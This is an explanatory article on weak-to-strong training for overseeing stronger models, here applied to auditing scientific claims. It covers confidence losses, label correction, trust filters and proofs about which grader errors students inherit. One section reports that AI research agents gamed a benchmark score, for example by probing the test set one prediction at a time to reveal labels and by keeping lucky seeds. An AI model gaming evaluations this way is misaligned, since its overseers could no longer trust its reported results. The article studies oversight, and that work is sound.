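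This is a correlation, and judging chatbot replies is very different from judging experiments. It still suggests a limit for audits. If the student has no usable concept of a valid comparison between groups, it is unlikely to learn one from the labels of a grader that also lacks it.

The grader does seem to contribute some knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports results for 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same language tasks. The student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the grader got wrong and the ceiling model got right, which fits the idea that it used knowledge it already had. But it was also right on 42.2% of the questions that the ceiling model got wrong and the grader got right. Some of these correct answers may be luck, since two training runs of the same model don't make identical mistakes, but some probably came from the grader.

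In the same experiments, gains were larger when the grader and the untrained student made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the models' difference in accuracy. This is a reason to choose a grader from a different model family than the student.

### How much the student copies

The students in the 2023 experiment did copy some of their graders' errors, since they agreed with the graders more often than the graders were right. A perfect student would agree with a 60%-accurate grader on 60% of yes-or-no questions. If a student agrees on 75%, it must share the grader's mistake on at least 15% of the questions.

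The student also copied the grader more as training went on. When the gap between them was large, the student's accuracy on clean labels often rose and then fell, well before it had gone through the training data once. The student was learning patterns in the grader's errors rather than memorising individual labels, since it had not seen any example twice.

Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language datasets and about 5 points in reward modelling, compared with training to the end. But finding that moment requires clean labels. Stopping based on agreement with the weak labels, which requires no clean ones, achieved only about a third of the possible gain on the language datasets.

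Larger students copied fewer of the grader's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models have difficulty reproducing the mistakes of small ones, at least from a limited number of examples.

A student improves more on its grader when the grader's mistakes are harder to reproduce. In one test with SciQ, the researchers built simple classifiers on a mid-sized model's activations. The grader used some of the activations and the student used all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce the grader exactly, and it hardly improved on the grader. The researchers then replaced the grader's labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the grader's overall accuracy. The student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels themselves.

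Random errors in the weak grader's labels largely cancel out over many examples, but the student learns errors that follow a learnable pattern. Mathematical accounts of inherited errors also predict this. A weak grader's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how good its student will be, since two graders that are both right 80% of the time can produce very different students.

### Rewarding confident disagreement

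To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. They added a term, the auxiliary confidence loss, that rewards the student for being confident in its own judgement even when the grader disagrees:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), g(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x)).

In an audit, the terms would mean the following:

- x is a claim with its evidence.
- f(x) is the student's probability that the claim is unsupported.
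- g(x) is the grader's probability that it is unsupported.
- f̂(x) is the student's own view as a firm verdict: 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.
- CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from a target. For a probability p and a target q, it is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).
- α is the weight of the student's own verdict.

The formula is equivalent to training the student on a blended target, (1 − α)g(x) + αf̂(x). Suppose the grader gives a claim a 0.3 probability of being unsupported, the student gives it 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary training pulls the student's probability towards 0.3. In the blended target, the student's 0.8 is above the threshold and so counts as 1. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which raises the student's probability slightly.

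The weight starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns from the grader what the task is. It ends at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

With the smallest grader and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the gap is this wide, the grader makes many mistakes and the student already knows enough to answer most of the questions, so when the student confidently disagrees with the grader, it tends to be right. The student's agreement with the grader decreased mainly on questions the grader had got wrong. The student also overfitted less, so using clean labels instead of weak ones to choose when to stop training now added only about 5 points to PGR.

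The method cannot distinguish a justified disagreement from a confident mistake. If the grader correctly gives a claim a 0.7 probability of being unsupported and the student gives it 0.2, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, which pushes the student further toward its error. In an audit, a student that already rated claim C as supported would be trained to rate it that way with more confidence. For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also failed to help, or did harm, on some datasets where larger models performed worse even with clean labels, and it did not work on OpenAI's chat preference data.

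The threshold is another problem, because Burns and colleagues set it so that half of the examples in each batch counted as positive, which suited their balanced datasets. If only 10% of scientific claims are unsupported, the same setting would wrongly treat at least 40 of every 100 claims as unsupported. The researchers say that for unbalanced data the share should come from the grader's predictions, but a grader that misses many unsupported claims will underestimate their share. Early tests of related confidence methods on very unbalanced data gave poor results, so auditors should not expect the headline figure to hold for such data.

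### Two reasons the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues describe two important differences between their experiment and human supervision of more capable models, and both also matter for scientific audits.

First, imitation may be easier for future models. Today's large models have had little training in predicting small models' outputs, but models that learn from human writing may become very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones. A student could then learn to predict its grader's judgement instead of assessing the claim. To test an extreme case, the researchers added a sentence stating the grader's judgement to every question. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

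In an audit the grader really is a small model, so this difference is less of a concern. But some graders have predictable faults that a strong student could easily learn. For example, a grader might approve any number that appears somewhere in the result files, as the simple search did in the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues. When Burns and colleagues made labels wrong on the longest examples, students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a real grader's errors. Auditors should check the weak labels for such shortcuts and keep the grader's verdicts and explanations out of the text that the student reads.

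The second difference is that the models had probably already seen human answers to similar questions during their initial training, because simple science questions like those in SciQ are common online. This makes the right answers easier to draw out than knowledge that no human has written down.

For scientific claims, the student's advantage depends on what its initial training covered. Many texts describe the link between vitamin C and scurvy, so a student could correct a grader's mistake about it from memory. Textbooks also explain the statistical error in claim C, although published papers contain the error too. No text from the initial training states which run produced the 91% in claim B, or whether a new finding will hold up. In those cases, the student can rely only on its general skill at checking evidence.

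One smaller experiment avoided this problem. An older image classifier, AlexNet, labelled photographs for two newer vision models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of the images. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%, and the other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. Weak labels can evidently draw out a distinction that nobody has stated to the model. But the flaw in a new scientific result may not be visible in the report, whereas the features that separate a dog from a car are visible in the photograph.

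### A replication with open models

The GPT-4 base models are not public, so EleutherAI's 2024 replication is an important check. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B as the grader and Llama 3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters, as the student. It covered 25 language datasets and scored the models by AUROC instead of accuracy. On four datasets every model was almost perfect, which left no gap to measure. PGR was above zero on all the other 21.

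Their attempts to improve the method mostly failed. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 and 0.079 on two tests). This doesn't contradict the loss's success in the 2023 experiment, where it also had little effect at roughly these model sizes. Two other changes to the loss were not convincingly better than ordinary training either.

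The researchers also had the student relabel its own training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this produced no consistent gain. They also trained probes on the student's activations, but it didn't help to replace the weak labels with the probes' labels or to remove the 10% of examples on which probe and grader disagreed most. Burns and colleagues had found that filtering by the grader's own confidence helped only when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy.

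EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That may be true for simple language questions, but it does not hold in general, since Wen and colleagues later used more elaborate methods to reach a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences.

The replication also found that results varied widely between datasets, with no reliable way to predict which method would help. The researchers conclude that anyone using weak-to-strong training needs a separate set of trustworthy labels to check whether the student has learned the intended task. For a scientific audit, that means paying experts to judge a sample of claims, including some that are difficult for the weak grader.

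## Which training methods get the most out of weak labels?

EleutherAI tested only a few changes to ordinary fine-tuning. In 2026, Wen and colleagues used AI agents to search much more widely. Other researchers rewrite the weak labels or discard the doubtful ones. Nearly all of these methods use information that the weak labels don't contain, either knowledge already in the student model or clean labels from another source.

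### An automated search for methods

The grader in this study was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The models judged which of two chat replies people preferred and whether math solutions and pieces of code were correct. The test sets included material that was harder than the training data or came from other sources.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat task. They tried ordinary training on weak labels, training only on labels the grader was confident about, drawing out the student's own answers without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the grader. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the task for five days, or 800 hours combined, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

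The agents couldn't see the clean labels directly, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get back a PGR score, so they could pick whatever did best on the test set. That probably makes the PGR of 0.97 somewhat too high. An auditor without clean labels couldn't select methods this way.

Results on the other two tasks are better evidence. The researchers took two methods from the chat task and allowed changes only to their settings. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker on code.

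The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct.
- On code, they worked out which solutions came from the same model, and which models were usually right. They also ran the code against tests of their own, which made the grader unnecessary.
- They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one.
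- They changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Some of the shortcuts on mathematics and code also worked on the harder test sets, so a harder test from a similar source may not expose them. A scientific audit could have the same problem, because some agents produce far more traceable numbers than others, and a student might learn to recognise which agent wrote a report instead of checking its claims.

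### Estimating where the grader errs

One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, corrects the weak labels before the student trains on them. In an audit it would work as follows:

1. Ask the strong model, before any fine-tuning, whether the evidence supports each claim. Vary the wording and the order of the options. The average answer gives a prior probability that the claim is unsupported.
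2. Record how confident the grader was, how strongly the strong model leaned one way, how stable its answers were, and whether the two models agreed.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the grader flags unsupported claims of this kind, and how often it wrongly flags supported ones. The estimates are those that make the observed weak labels most probable, so this step needs no clean labels.
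4. Combine the prior with the grader's label by Bayes' rule.
5. Train the student on the resulting probabilities, use its predictions to estimate the grader's error rates again, and recompute the labels. The agents' version does this twice.

Let π be the prior probability that a claim is unsupported, t the grader's rate of flagging unsupported claims like it, and f its rate of flagging supported ones. If the grader labels the claim as supported, the probability that it is in fact unsupported is

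π(1 − t) / [π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Suppose π = 0.7, t = 0.4 and f = 0.1. The result is 0.42/0.69, or about 0.61, so the student trains on a label that leans towards "unsupported" even though the grader labelled the claim "supported". If a better grader had t = 0.95, the result would be about 0.11, and the student's training label would agree with the grader's.

The correction depends on the strong model's existing knowledge. If the model's prior for claim C (the faulty comparison of p-values) is 0.1, the corrected probability is about 0.07. Like the confidence loss, the method can therefore reinforce a shared mistake.

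This also seems to be why the method failed in production. Wen and colleagues tried it with Claude Sonnet 4 on a chat helpfulness dataset, and the best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked it to answer A or B in one word, and they suspect letting it reason first would work better.

### Looking for a truth direction inside the student

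Another of the agents' methods, which builds on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), reached 0.93 on the chat task. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced CCS as a way to get answers from a model's activations without using labels. CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

1. Turn each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no.
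2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average of all the "yes" activations from each "yes" activation, and do the same for "no", so that the wording itself doesn't separate them.
3. Fit a linear probe that converts the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two statements are true.
4. Adjust the probe to minimise (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)², averaged over all the questions.

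The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, because a probe that always output 0.5 would otherwise have zero loss. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on clean labels gave 83.7%. CCS can find only what a labelled probe could also find, so the answers must already be present in the activations. It also doesn't reveal which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers used whichever choice scored better on the test set. A probe can represent things other than truth consistently, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS may find some other prominent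 feature instead.

The agents' method uses the grader to settle the direction and CCS to judge the grader's labels:

1. Fit a CCS probe at each layer of the student, using both orders of every pair of replies, and keep the layer with the lowest loss.
2. Choose the direction that agrees with the grader on most examples.
3. Resample the training data. Examples on which the probe and the grader agree appear often, especially if either is confident. Examples on which they disagree nearly disappear.
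4. Fine-tune the student once on the resampled weak labels.
5. Make small random changes to the student and move towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the two replies swap places. This step uses no labels.
6. Repeat the whole process with 16 random seeds and average the answers, leaving out the most extreme ones.

Scientific claims don't come in pairs, so an audit would have to make pairs from statements such as "the evidence supports this claim" and "the evidence does not support this claim". A student that accepts claim C every time would score perfectly on the consistency check. Even if the student could detect the flaw, the method would usually drop the claim from training, because the probe and the grader would disagree. The posterior-label method could instead use the student's low confidence in the claim to correct the label.

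### Letting the strong model rewrite the labels

Label refinement is a simpler way to use the strong model's knowledge. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) put some of the weak model's answers in the strong model's prompt as examples. The strong model infers the task from them and writes new answers for the rest of the training questions. The researchers then fine-tune the strong model on these new answers.

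One test used weak models' answers to teach GPT-3.5-Turbo to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon-7B answered John Wayne, in pirate style. Given such examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo produced a refined answer that kept the style but named the right actor, Paul Newman. Fine-tuning it directly on the weak answers taught it the style along with some of the errors. On mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate than before when fine-tuned on the weak answers and more accurate when fine-tuned on refined ones. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from the refined answers.

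The same researchers tested GPT-4o-mini on questions that invite common misconceptions, and GPT-4o rated the content of its answers from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini scored between 7.1 and 7.6 with refined answers, depending on the weak model, and between 2.9 and 5.3 with bootstrapping.

Under the assumptions of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), both refinement and direct training on weak labels leave some error however many examples there are. The paper assumes that the strong model knows several possible tasks and infers the intended one from weak examples. Because the strong model treats those examples as correct, their errors can distort its inference. In an audit, if the grader consistently accepts claims whose numbers match the source, the strong model may infer a looser standard than intended, in which a claim counts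 as supported whenever its numbers match.

Some methods from 2026 transfer only what the small model learned from its training. *Allspark* (2026) describes one that compares the small model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, and rewards the strong model for outputs that became more likely. In principle, this could avoid passing on the small model's general ignorance, which was present both before and after training, but it would not remove mistakes the small model picked up during training.

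### Training only on trusted labels

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) discard doubtful weak labels and leave the rest unchanged. A trust function is a small neural network that estimates whether a weak label is right. It takes as input the grader's hidden state, which is the grader's last-layer activations at the final word of its answer. The researchers train the network on questions with clean labels, then use it to score the grader's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

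The table shows accuracy in percent. In each row, every trained student received the same number of examples.

| Task | Grader and student | Untrained student | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3 1.7B and 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
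| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B and 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report the share of the improvement from clean labels that the trusted labels recover, which is not PGR. In the first row, the grader scored 52.6%, so the untrained student already has a PGR of 0.78, and the student trained on unfiltered labels has 0.97. That left little for the filter to add, but it helped noticeably in the second row.

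A student trained on trusted labels can beat one trained on clean labels because the filter also changes which examples the student sees. In chess, the filter tended to select easier puzzles. When the researchers trained the Qwen3 14B student on its filtered puzzles with clean labels, accuracy was 43.6%. This was close to the 44.1% with the grader's own labels and well above the 39.9% with clean labels on ordinary puzzles.

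The filter needs clean labels, although these may come from a different dataset with the same format. In chess, its AUROC was 0.76 with 100 clean labels, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. For general knowledge, the researchers used about 100,000 labelled exam questions.

A filter trained on those exam questions worked well on other multiple-choice tests on average, but its performance varied. Its AUROC was almost 1 on three of the five tests, possibly because the training questions overlapped with the tests. On SciQ, which contains science questions, it was 0.85 with the Qwen3 grader and 0.78 with the OLMo2 grader. A filter trained on chess was barely better than guessing on multiple-choice questions (AUROC 0.56). Auditors would therefore probably need clean labels for judgements of scientific support, not for general exam questions.

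### Could a trust function catch claim C?

A trust function works when the grader's hidden state differs between right and wrong answers. It may not differ for claim C. If the grader misses the flaw, its hidden state may be similar to that for a sound claim. The filter would then keep the wrong label, and the student would learn to accept such comparisons.

The filter could still learn that the grader is unreliable on a whole type of claim. Suppose the filter's clean labels include many comparisons between subgroups, and 40% of the comparisons that the grader accepts are faulty. If nothing in the hidden state separates the faulty ones from the sound ones, a well-calibrated filter gives every accepted comparison a trust score of about 0.6. A strict threshold then removes them all from the training data. This prevents the student from learning the error, but people would have to label those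 claims to teach it the right answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't test flaws that the grader cannot recognise, so both outcomes are guesses.

The researchers also describe a way to set the threshold with a small set of clean labels from the target task. If a share r of n trusted labels turns out to be wrong, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If the grader gets 3% of 500 trusted labels wrong and δ = 0.05, the bound on its error rate is about 8.5%. This bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, and trying many thresholds weakens the guarantee. It also limits only the average error across all the trusted labels. If claims like C make up 1% of them and the grader gets every one wrong, the bound can still be below a 10% limit.

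### A verifier for biological reasoning

The closest test on scientific content is *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026), which trained a verifier to score each step of an argument. The training questions were about what happens in a cell when researchers suppress a gene, such as whether suppressing ABCF1 in a line of liver cells changes the activity of another gene, ARCN1. Experiments have established the answers, but having experts label millions of reasoning steps would be too expensive.

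1. Qwen3-4B wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning, with about 4.2 million steps.
2. Qwen3-32B judged every step three times, with different background material.
3. Smaller Qwen3 models continued the reasoning from each step eight times. A step counted as correct if enough of the continuations reached the right final answer.
4. A majority vote turned these judgements into one label per step.
5. The researchers measured how far the labellers agreed on a step, and how far they agreed on the 20 most similar steps. This divided the steps into four groups, from agreement on both measures to agreement on neither.
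6. They trained a verifier, also based on Qwen3-4B, on all the labels or on a selection. One kind of selection balanced the four groups, and another used only the labels from certain groups.

To test the verifier, the researchers had a model write eight chains of reasoning per question and took the answer from the chain the verifier scored highest. Average F1 across four cell lines was 68.5%, compared with 57.8% for a majority vote among the eight answers and 58.6% for the best existing verifier. On the one cell line the verifier had not seen in training, F1 was 64.0%, compared with 55.6% for a majority vote.

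Selecting labels reduced the data needed more than it improved results. On the unseen cell line, a verifier trained on 100,000 selected chains reached about 64.5%, slightly above the 64.0% for all 351,000. Training only on the steps where both measures showed agreement used 62% of the labels and gave about 64%. Theory offers one reason more weak labels may not help. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a linear model in which the student beats its grader only when the number of labels is within a certain range. Below that range the student learns too little, and above it the student also learns the grader's noise.

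This experiment differs from the audit in important ways. The main labeller had eight times as many parameters as the verifier, though replacing it with Qwen3-4B barely changed the result (68.6%). More importantly, all the labellers used the true final answer, which auditors of a new claim don't have. That probably helps explain why the verifier did so much better than Qwen3-32B did when choosing among the answers itself (50.7%). The test also measured only final answers, so it doesn't show how many faulty steps the verifier caught.

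Agreement between graders wouldn't prevent an audit from getting claim C wrong either. If several graders don't understand the same statistical concept, they will agree on the wrong label for this claim and for similar ones. The method would then put those labels in the group it treats as most reliable.

### Why some clean labels are necessary

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that weak labels alone cannot always show whether training on them helps. For linear students and squared error, they construct two possible worlds with the same inputs, graders' labels and trained students, but different correct answers. Training on the same grader's labels reduces the mean squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 in one world and raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the other. No amount of data without the correct answers can distinguish these worlds.

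The number of clean labels needed to choose between graders depends on how many relevant differences the unlabelled data doesn't resolve, not on the size of the student's internal representation. This suggests that a modest expert-labelled sample could help a lot. However, the proof doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of language models, which isn't linear.

### Has anyone tested the whole audit?

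A full test would train a larger model on a small model's judgements of scientific support, then measure how well it finds unsupported claims in its own reports. General searches of the weak-to-strong literature turned up no such experiment, though they could have missed one that goes by another name. Several studies test parts of it:

| Study | Who supplied the labels | What the labels were | What the researchers scored |
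|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | A model one-eighth the student's size | Judgements of chat replies, mathematics and code | Judgements of other models' work |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Mostly smaller models | Answers to exam questions, some on science, and chess moves | The student's own answers and moves |
| Chan and colleagues | Mainly a larger model, with access to the true answers | Judgements of steps in biological reasoning | Final answers that the verifier selected |
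| Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues | Weaker models | Example answers, including explanations of science | The content and style of the student's own answers |

The missing experiment could be run with current models. To estimate recall, experts would have to check a random sample of the claims the student did not flag, as well as those it did. The researchers would also need to test the strong model before fine-tuning, in addition to the usual grader, student and ceiling.

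## What happens to errors that the weak grader cannot represent?

None of these training methods reliably handles claim C, the faulty comparison of p-values. The mathematics of a very simple student model shows why. It also shows which of the grader's errors disappear in training, which ones the student learns, and what extra information could fill the gaps in the labels.

### Which errors the student keeps

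Suppose every claim has a true support score f, which is higher when the evidence supports the claim better. The grader gives the claim a score g, so the grader's error is e = g − f. We measure the size of an error by averaging its square over all claims.

The student scores each claim by adding up certain features of it with adjustable weights. Training finds the weights that minimize the average squared difference between the student's scores and the grader's, an operation called projection. This keeps the part of the grader's scores that the student can reproduce exactly and discards the remainder, which is uncorrelated with everything the student can compute.

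The grader's error splits in the same way, into a part e₁ that the student can reproduce and a part e₂ that it can't. If the student's features are also rich enough to express the true scores, then

grader's error = ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖²

student's error = ‖e₁‖²,

where ‖·‖² stands for the average square. The student inherits e₁ and filters out e₂. It never judges whether a label is right. It drops some errors only because it has no way to express them, and it keeps the others even if a person would find them obvious.

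Two graders with equally large errors can therefore differ greatly in their value to a student. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the graders' average error is 5 both times, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. In one of their simulations, the rank correlation between a grader's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when they had more structure.

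### An example with three features

Let u, v and w be independent features of a claim, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability.

- u is +1 if the numbers and wording match the source. The grader can check this.
- v is +1 if the statistical reasoning is sound. The grader doesn't understand this.
- w is an irrelevant quirk that affects the grader's scores, such as the way the small model happens to split a sentence into word fragments. The student has no matching feature.

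The true score is u + 0.6v, the grader's score is u + 0.8w, and the student can use u and v but not w.

The grader's error is 0.8w − 0.6v, which has size 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00. The student gives u a weight of 1, as the grader does, and gives v a weight of 0 because v is uncorrelated with the labels. Its score is therefore u, and its error has size 0.36. This is 64% smaller than the grader's error, even though the student was trained without any clean labels.

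| Kind of claim | True score | Grader's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers match, reasoning sound | 1.6 | 1.8 or 0.2 | 1 |
| Numbers match, reasoning faulty (claim C) | 0.4 | 1.8 or 0.2 | 1 |
| Numbers don't match, reasoning sound | −0.4 | −0.2 or −1.8 | −1 |
| Numbers don't match, reasoning faulty | −1.6 | −0.2 or −1.8 | −1 |

The student improves on the erratic grader only by scoring more consistently. It still gives claim C the same score as a sound claim, so no threshold can separate them. Among claims whose numbers match, its AUROC for detecting faulty reasoning is 0.5, the same as guessing.

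The improvement also depends on the student being unable to use w. A student that could use all three features would reproduce the grader's scores exactly and have an error of 1.00. Burns and colleagues saw a similar result when they gave a student all of the activations that its grader used.

If the student can't represent v either, it learns the same score, u, and has the same error, 0.36. But it would also have an error of 0.36 if it were trained on clean labels. Its PGR, calculated with squared errors, is therefore (1.00 − 0.36)/(1.00 − 0.36) = 1, compared with 0.64 for the student that can represent v. A student can thus have a perfect PGR and still miss every error of one kind, if it would also miss them when trained on clean labels.

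Li and Cai give the general formula for the student's error as A + ‖e₁‖², where A is the size of the part of the true scores that the student can't represent. The student outperforms the grader only if the filtered error ‖e₂‖² is larger than A.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

An auditor can't observe the student's true error without clean labels, but can observe how far its scores are from the grader's. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this distance the misfit and prove that

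student's error ≤ grader's error − misfit.

In the example, the misfit is the size of 0.8w, or 0.64, and the formula gives 1.00 − 0.64 = 0.36 exactly.

The proof treats the grader, the student and the truth as three points. The student is the closest point to the grader within the set of functions the student can learn. If the truth is also in that set, and the set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), the angle at the student's point is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the grader to the truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

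The result requires four things:

- Errors are average squared distances.
- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only the model's last linear layer.
- The true scores are in this set.
- The student finds the best possible fit over all claims, not only over a sample.

The grader can be any function. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for a student that comes only within a small squared distance ε of the truth and learns from n weak labels. This version adds terms that shrink like √ε and n^(−1/4), so halving the sampling term takes about sixteen times as many labels. In their experiments, which included synthetic data and predictions of molecular properties, the improvement closely matched the misfit.

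However, a student can have a large misfit and still be worse than its grader. Li and Cai describe a student that outputs half of whatever score it trains on, which can happen under heavy regularisation. If the true score is 1 and the grader gets it right, this student answers 0.5. The misfit is 0.25, and the student's error is 0.25 higher than the grader's. The theorem doesn't apply because the student isn't the best fit to the labels.

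Even when the theorem applies, the misfit measures the error that training removed, not the error that remains. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the grader with the smallest difference between its own error and the misfit. That difference estimates the remaining error, but an auditor needs clean labels to measure the grader's own error.

### The same labels with a different truth

Suppose the true score is u − 0.6v instead of u + 0.6v. The grader still outputs u + 0.8w, the student still learns u, and their errors are still 1.00 and 0.36, but sound reasoning now makes a claim less well supported. The labels are consistent with this, although people can reject it as absurd because they know some statistics.

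It is more realistic to be unsure how much the reasoning matters. The same labels are compatible with a true score of u + cv for any number c. If c = 0, comparisons like claim C are harmless and the student's error is 0. If c = 2, the student's error is 4. In both cases, the misfit and the improvement over the grader are both 0.64.

Li and Cai prove that adding any function h to the truth and subtracting it from the grader's error leaves the labels unchanged. The result is two possible worlds with the same labels, so a procedure that uses only claims and weak labels behaves identically in both worlds, however many students it trains and compares. In their example, training on the same labels helps in one world and does harm in the other. In a variant closer to the case here, the student can represent the truth, so auditors can calculate how much training improved on the labels. But they still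 can't tell how to combine two graders, because the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other.

Knowing how accurate the graders are isn't enough to predict whether a student trained on their labels will be more accurate than they are. In another of Li and Cai's constructions, the true score is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z, where u, v and z are independent features. Two graders have each learned the correct answers as well as they can, but one can represent only u and the other only v. Both have an error of 5 in either case. The student has a single feature that mixes all three. When trained on the first grader's labels, it has an error of 4.83 if the true score contains +2z and 7.5 if it contains −2z.

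Adding a second grader helps if it can represent something the first one can't. Li and Cai show that if auditors knew exactly how each grader's training turns the truth into labels, the labels would determine the true scores except in directions that no grader can represent. Nobody has such an exact description of a language model, but it still makes sense to choose a second grader that can represent different errors. A second general-purpose grader of the same size may add nothing on claim C, while a small program that checks statistical tests might help.

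### How few clean labels can settle it

Clean labels can resolve this ambiguity, and it may not take many. Suppose auditors suspect that v matters, and experts score n randomly chosen claims. If yᵢ is the expert's score for claim i, the auditors can estimate the weight of v as

ĉ = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − uᵢ)vᵢ.

Suppose the experts' scores contain random errors with a variance of 1, equal to the variance of u. With 25 claims, the standard error of the estimate is 0.2, so a true weight of 0.6 is three standard errors from zero, and the auditors would almost certainly get the sign right. Adding ĉv to the student's score would reduce its expected error from 0.36 to 0.04.

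Li and Cai prove a general bound on the expected loss from choosing imperfectly among students trained on different graders' labels. The loss is at most proportional to d/n, where d is the number of unresolved differences between those students. In the worst case, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

They also simulated how many clean labels auditors would need to identify the graders whose labels a student improves on. When all the graders left the same question open, about 100 to 110 clean labels were enough, whether there were 2 graders or 256. When each grader left a different question open, the number needed rose with the number of graders, from 175 to 749.

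These small numbers hold only if somebody has thought of v. If no grader can represent v and no student uses it, a sample of clean labels will show that the students make errors, but not what the errors have in common. Estimating a separate weight for each of 1,000 candidate features would take roughly 25,000 clean labels to reach the same error of 0.04.

A random sample can also miss the problem. If claims like C make up 1% of all claims, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none, so it matters how auditors select claims for expert checks.

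### Similar claims can correct a wrong label

Without clean labels, the student needs an assumption about how the truth relates to the labels. One possibility is that similar claims should usually get the same verdict.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies students that treat similar inputs alike. Suppose a grader flags most claims that cite a missing paper but accepts a few with unusual wording. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy those few wrong labels without also mislabelling many paraphrases that the grader labelled correctly. It therefore matches the grader's labels better overall if it flags those few claims too.

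To state this exactly, take all the claims with the same true verdict. Let α be the share that the grader labels wrongly, which must be below one half, and let D be the share on which the student disagrees with the grader. The number c measures how well similar claims connect the grader's successes with its failures. Any large enough group of correctly labelled claims must have neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. If the group contains half of the correctly labelled claims, for example, its neighbours must include more than c/2 of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same verdict, and that doesn't disagree with the labels too often,

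student's error rate ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c).

With α = 0.2, D = 0.2 and c = 0.9, the bound is 0.13, so the student must be better than the grader. With c = 0, the bound is 0.4, so it no longer guarantees this. Lang and colleagues also prove a version with a more realistic requirement, that the student gives most claims the same verdict as it gives most of their neighbours.

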